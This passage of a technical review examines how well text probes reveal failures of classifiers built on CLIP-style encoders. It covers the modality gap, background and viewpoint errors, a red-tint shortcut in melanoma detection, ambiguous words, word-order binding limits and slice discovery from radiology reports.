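Imbalance also limits how closely matching pairs can align. The team trained two image encoders with the same starting weights on pairs of identical photographs, and the distance between the encoders' average embeddings grew from 0 to 0.058. When the team randomly cropped one photograph in half of the pairs, the distance grew to 0.265. In CLIP models trained on real captions, cutting the captions to a half or a quarter of their length also widened the gap.

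Adding "wet" to a probe text may change its embedding more than wet feathers change the embedding of a photograph. The classifier would then seem more sensitive to wetness than it is. A similar exaggeration of colour could be one reason for DrML's false alarm about pink triangles.

Object bias doesn't prove that encoders ignore attributes, though. On one dataset, CLIP chose the right adjective for 19% of photographs and the right object for 45%, but several adjectives can fit the same photograph. Across the 98 encoders, a stronger object bias wasn't clearly associated with worse attribute recognition.

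### Why a sentence resembles an average photograph

Training pulls the embedding of a sentence towards the average of the photographs it describes. If photographs x₁ to xₙ share a caption with embedding y, the part of the loss that pulls them together depends on

x₁·y + … + xₙ·y = n(x̄·y)

where x̄ is the average of the photographs' embeddings. Among vectors of length one, this is largest when y points in the same direction as x̄. Awkward angles, hidden beaks and stray objects differ from one photograph to the next, so they largely cancel in the average. The loss also pushes y away from other photographs, but that doesn't restore the details of any single picture.

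Zaazou and Thomas (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*. They pasted the same cut-out object onto random backgrounds and averaged the image embeddings. As the number of backgrounds grew, the average moved closer to the text embedding of the object and further from those of the backgrounds. They varied only the background, so we don't know whether unusual poses also average out.

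A sentence about a gull in a forest can have a large margin even if the classifier fails whenever leaves hide half the bird, because the sentence's single margin doesn't show how widely the margins on photographs vary.

The sentence also names the bird. Both effects probably helped Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet probe score higher on prompts than on photographs.

### Viewpoint, size and look-alikes

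A classifier can do badly on photographs with a certain background for reasons other than the background. CounterAnimals is a benchmark that uses the drop in accuracy between an easy and a hard set of animal photographs as a sign of reliance on backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) examines CLIP's individual mistakes on this benchmark. The method groups the patches of a photograph into clusters, hides each cluster from the encoder in turn, and measures how far the score of the predicted class falls. If the patches that matter lie mainly outside the animal, the mistake counts as background-driven. If they lie on the animal, a language model judges whether the predicted class looks similar to the right one.

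CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the photographs in the easy set and 46.6% in the hard set. Of all these mistakes, 60.4% were confusions between similar classes, such as a jaguar labeled as a cheetah, and only 6.7% were caused by the background. Background-driven mistakes made up 6.2% of the errors on the easy set and 7.3% on the hard set, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of the photographs. This increase of 1.4 percentage points explains only about a tenth of the 14.5-point difference in error rate between the sets.

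Text probes are badly suited to the most common kind of mistake here, because "a photo of a jaguar" has no spots to misread.

Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR (COntrolled VARiants) to separate the causes. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 backgrounds. They then changed the viewpoint, size or orientation of these pictures, which gave 396,000 images in all. The table shows results for one of OpenAI's CLIP models and for the most accurate of the 18 models they tested.

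| Change to the picture | CLIP accuracy | CLIP errors driven by background | Best model's accuracy | Best model's errors driven by background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 52.2% | 15.6% | 65.2% | 15.9% |
| Also mirrored | 52.3% | 13.8% | 65.4% | 13.4% |
| Also rotated | 42.6% | 16.0% | 61.7% | 15.4% |
| Also upside down | 35.2% | 14.2% | 55.0% | 14.9% |
| Also a new viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 36.7% | 16.8% |
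| Also a smaller object | 25.0% | 33.9% | 39.3% | 30.4% |

A new viewpoint or a smaller object cuts accuracy by 26 to 29 points in both models. Smaller objects also double the share of errors caused by the background, presumably because the image contains less information about the object.

The method probably undercounts the influence of backgrounds. Changing only the backgrounds of the original photographs lowered CLIP's accuracy by 24 points, but the mistakes that the method attributes to backgrounds affect only about 7% of the new images. Either the editing model damaged many of the objects, or the method misses cases in which the background determines which of two similar animals CLIP chooses.

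A text probe for backgrounds could easily lead a tester to the wrong cause. Suppose gulls at sea usually look small because the photographer is on the shore, and the classifier fails on them because of their size. If "a photo of a gull on the sea" gets a low margin for some unrelated reason, the classifier's errors on photographs of gulls at sea will seem to confirm that water is the problem. The tester may then retrain the classifier on sentences about the sea, which would not fix its errors on small birds. A better check would be to paste the same gull, at the same size, onto sea and land.

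### Properties that are hard to word or easy to forget

A tester can describe size and viewpoint in a sentence such as "a tiny gull in the distance". But the embedding of that sentence may not resemble those of such photographs, because captions rarely give the size of an object in the frame. DrML's scores don't isolate the effect of blur, because they average the blurry-photo template with all the others. Fine texture is probably even harder to test with text, since few captions describe it and training rewards the encoders only for what captions contain.

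Other properties are easy to describe, but nobody thinks of them. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) reports one such property, a red tint in the background, in a classifier that separates melanoma from other skin lesions. The classifier is a linear probe on a medical version of CLIP. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few components chosen from 30,000, and measured how much each component contributed to the classifier's output. One of the most influential components for "not melanoma" responded to the red tint.

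When the team reddened the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The probe text "A reddish photo of a skin lesion" would have been simple to write, but a list of medical attributes might well omit the picture's tint. Adding random changes along the red direction during training reduced the drop in melanoma accuracy from 20.6 to 5.1 points.

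### Words with two meanings

Dreyer and colleagues also searched for images that match the name of the wrong class. They looked for components that contributed far more to such a match than they normally do for images of that class, then reviewed the results by hand. This gave 232 failure cases:

- 76 involved words with two meanings, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine.
- 78 involved compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat".
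- 21 involved writing inside the image.
- 57 involved spurious correlations.

These are failures of zero-shot classifiers. Linear probes handled ambiguity and writing better, but were more prone to spurious correlations. With a linear probe, ambiguity affects the test rather than the classifier. A classifier that recognises cranes in photographs could fail on "a photo of a crane in a harbour" because the text encoder places the sentence near building equipment.

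Better wording helps with some of these errors. Dreyer and colleagues measured how well a text separates true images of a class from misleading ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fuller class descriptions raised the score by 0.135 for words with two meanings and by 0.060 for compound nouns. Combining templates with fuller descriptions raised it by 0.117 for writing inside images. Neither made a measurable difference for spurious correlations.

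An image encoder's response to writing inside images is awkward to test with text. The sentence "A photo of a mug with the word crane on it" contains the word "crane", so the text encoder will respond to that word whether or not the image encoder responds to it when it is printed on a mug.

### Combinations, relations and word order

Compound nouns may cause trouble because CLIP represents a phrase largely as the sum of its parts. For 5,000 pairs such as "bird" and "swamp", Zaazou and Thomas compared the embedding of a combined phrase ("a photo of a bird, swamp") with the sum of the two separate embeddings. The average cosine similarity was 0.90 for one CLIP model and 0.93 for a SigLIP 2 model of the same size. It was 0.99 for Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, and 0.79 for BERT, a language model that adjusts each word's vector to its context.

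If the embedding of "gull, forest" were exactly proportional to the sum of the embeddings of "gull" and "forest", a linear classifier's margin on "gull, forest" would be proportional to the sum of its margins on the two words. Forests would lower the margin by much the same amount for every bird, and text could not reveal a failure that affects gulls in forests but not pelicans in forests. A cosine of 0.90 between the embedding and the sum still leaves a component of length 0.44 perpendicular to the sum, so text may reveal some failures specific to a combination.

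Other errors depend on which word goes with which. A hair-colour classifier might fail on a dark-haired man standing beside a blond woman, because it responds to the hair of the wrong person. The sentence for this scene and the sentence for a blond man beside a dark-haired woman contain the same words. For any linear classifier with weights w and two sentences with embeddings y and y′,

|w·y − w·y′| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖y − y′‖

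so if the text encoder places the two sentences close together, their margins will also be close, whatever the classifier does with photographs.

Text encoders often place sentences close together when they contain the same words in a different order. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reports that CLIP-style models score only slightly above chance on *Winoground*, an established test that pairs images with captions that differ in this way.

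Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, compared the text embeddings of original and altered captions. The average cosine similarity was 0.943 when a colour was changed and 0.992 when a spatial relation was changed, such as "on" to "beneath". Garg and Shani also trained a linear classifier to identify the relation from the embeddings of the original captions and tested it on the altered ones. It scored 7 points above chance, compared with 37 for a classifier trained only on word counts. With the encoder's representation of the relation word, the score was 93 points above chance, so the encoder represents the word but loses most of that information when it condenses the caption into one embedding.

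These captions contained up to five sentences, so the result is worse than it would be for a typical probe text. When Garg and Shani kept only the altered sentence, CLIP retained 52% of the word-count score, up from about 19%. But when they swapped subject and object, as in "cat on mat" and "mat on cat", a classifier told the versions apart only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, explains why training does so little about this. The contrastive loss penalises a confusion between "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog" only if both captions come up for comparison, which is rare. Lo proves that a model that ignores which colour goes with which object loses at most about

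p × ln 2

where p is the chance that a competing caption has the same words as the right one. If p is one in 10,000, that is 0.00007. The embeddings have room for the distinction, since in 18 existing encoders the swapped captions were only 25% to 35% as far apart as Lo's upper bound allows. Retraining helps somewhat, but *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports a gain of 21.9% on word order and only 5.8% on matching attributes to objects.

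Much of the difficulty arises even without combinations. In *Where Does Composition Break?*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) gave models an image and two short captions that differed in one object, attribute or relation. CLIP chose the right caption 69.5% of the time and SigLIP 2 74.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Putting the same choice inside a full caption caused a relative drop of only 2.3% in CLIP's score. They also found that changing one attribute shifts the text embedding less when the caption contains more attributes, which is a good reason to keep probe texts short and vary one attribute at a time.

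### Reports written about real cases

Text can work well for finding error slices when someone writes it while looking at the image. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, planted weaknesses in chest X-ray classifiers and searched for them with a version of Domino. They grouped the test cases by embeddings of the X-rays, of the radiologists' reports or of the metadata stored with each scan. Precision at 10 is the share of the best group's ten strongest members that belong to the planted slice.

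| Used to group the cases | Spurious correlation | Rare slice | Wrong training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Reports | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| No grouping | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Reports did about as well as X-rays on two of the weaknesses and better on the rare slice, X-rays taken from the side. The metadata records the view directly, so its score of 0.91 isn't surprising. With wrong labels, neither reports nor X-rays did noticeably better than no grouping. Liu and colleagues used the known answer to pick the best of up to five groups, which inflates the score of every method except the baseline.

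The result doesn't transfer to invented sentences, because the classifier never received the reports as input. Its mistakes were on real images, as in the original Domino, and the reports served only to group the cases. A report's embedding therefore doesn't have to resemble that of its X-ray, and the modality gap can't produce a false error.

A radiologist's report can also contain a clue that no tester would have listed. In the experiment with wrong labels, the planted slice was frontal X-rays, and the word that stood out in the failing groups was "portable". Portable machines take frontal X-rays, so the word pointed to the right images even though it doesn't describe the view.

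### Telling missing words from a misplaced embedding

When a sentence comes out right and the matching photographs don't, the sentence may lack the relevant words, or the encoder may put those words in the wrong place. A tester could separate the two by changing one property in both. Let x and x′ be the embeddings of a photograph before and after the change, and y and y′ the embeddings of its sentence without and with words for it. For a linear probe with weights w, compare

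w·(x′ − x) with w·(y′ − y)

and average the first over many photographs. Any part of the modality gap that stays the same before and after the change cancels.

For example, suppose that shrinking the gull in photographs taken at sea lowers their average margin by 1.5, from 1.2 to −0.3, and that "a photo of a gull on the sea" has a margin of 1.0. If "a photo of a tiny, distant gull on the sea" has a margin of −0.4, the margin falls by nearly as much for text as for photographs, and the original sentence missed the error only because it didn't mention the gull's size. If the new sentence still has a margin of 0.9, the encoder hasn't captured what "tiny" and "distant" mean for a photograph, though the tester should try several wordings before concluding this. If shrinking the gull had barely changed the margin on photographs either, size wouldn't be the cause of the errors.

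COVAR contains suitable image pairs for size, viewpoint and orientation, but Agarwal and colleagues used it only to test zero-shot classifiers on images. The differences x′ − x and y′ − y don't depend on the classifier, so a team could compute them once per encoder and reuse them with every linear probe built on it.
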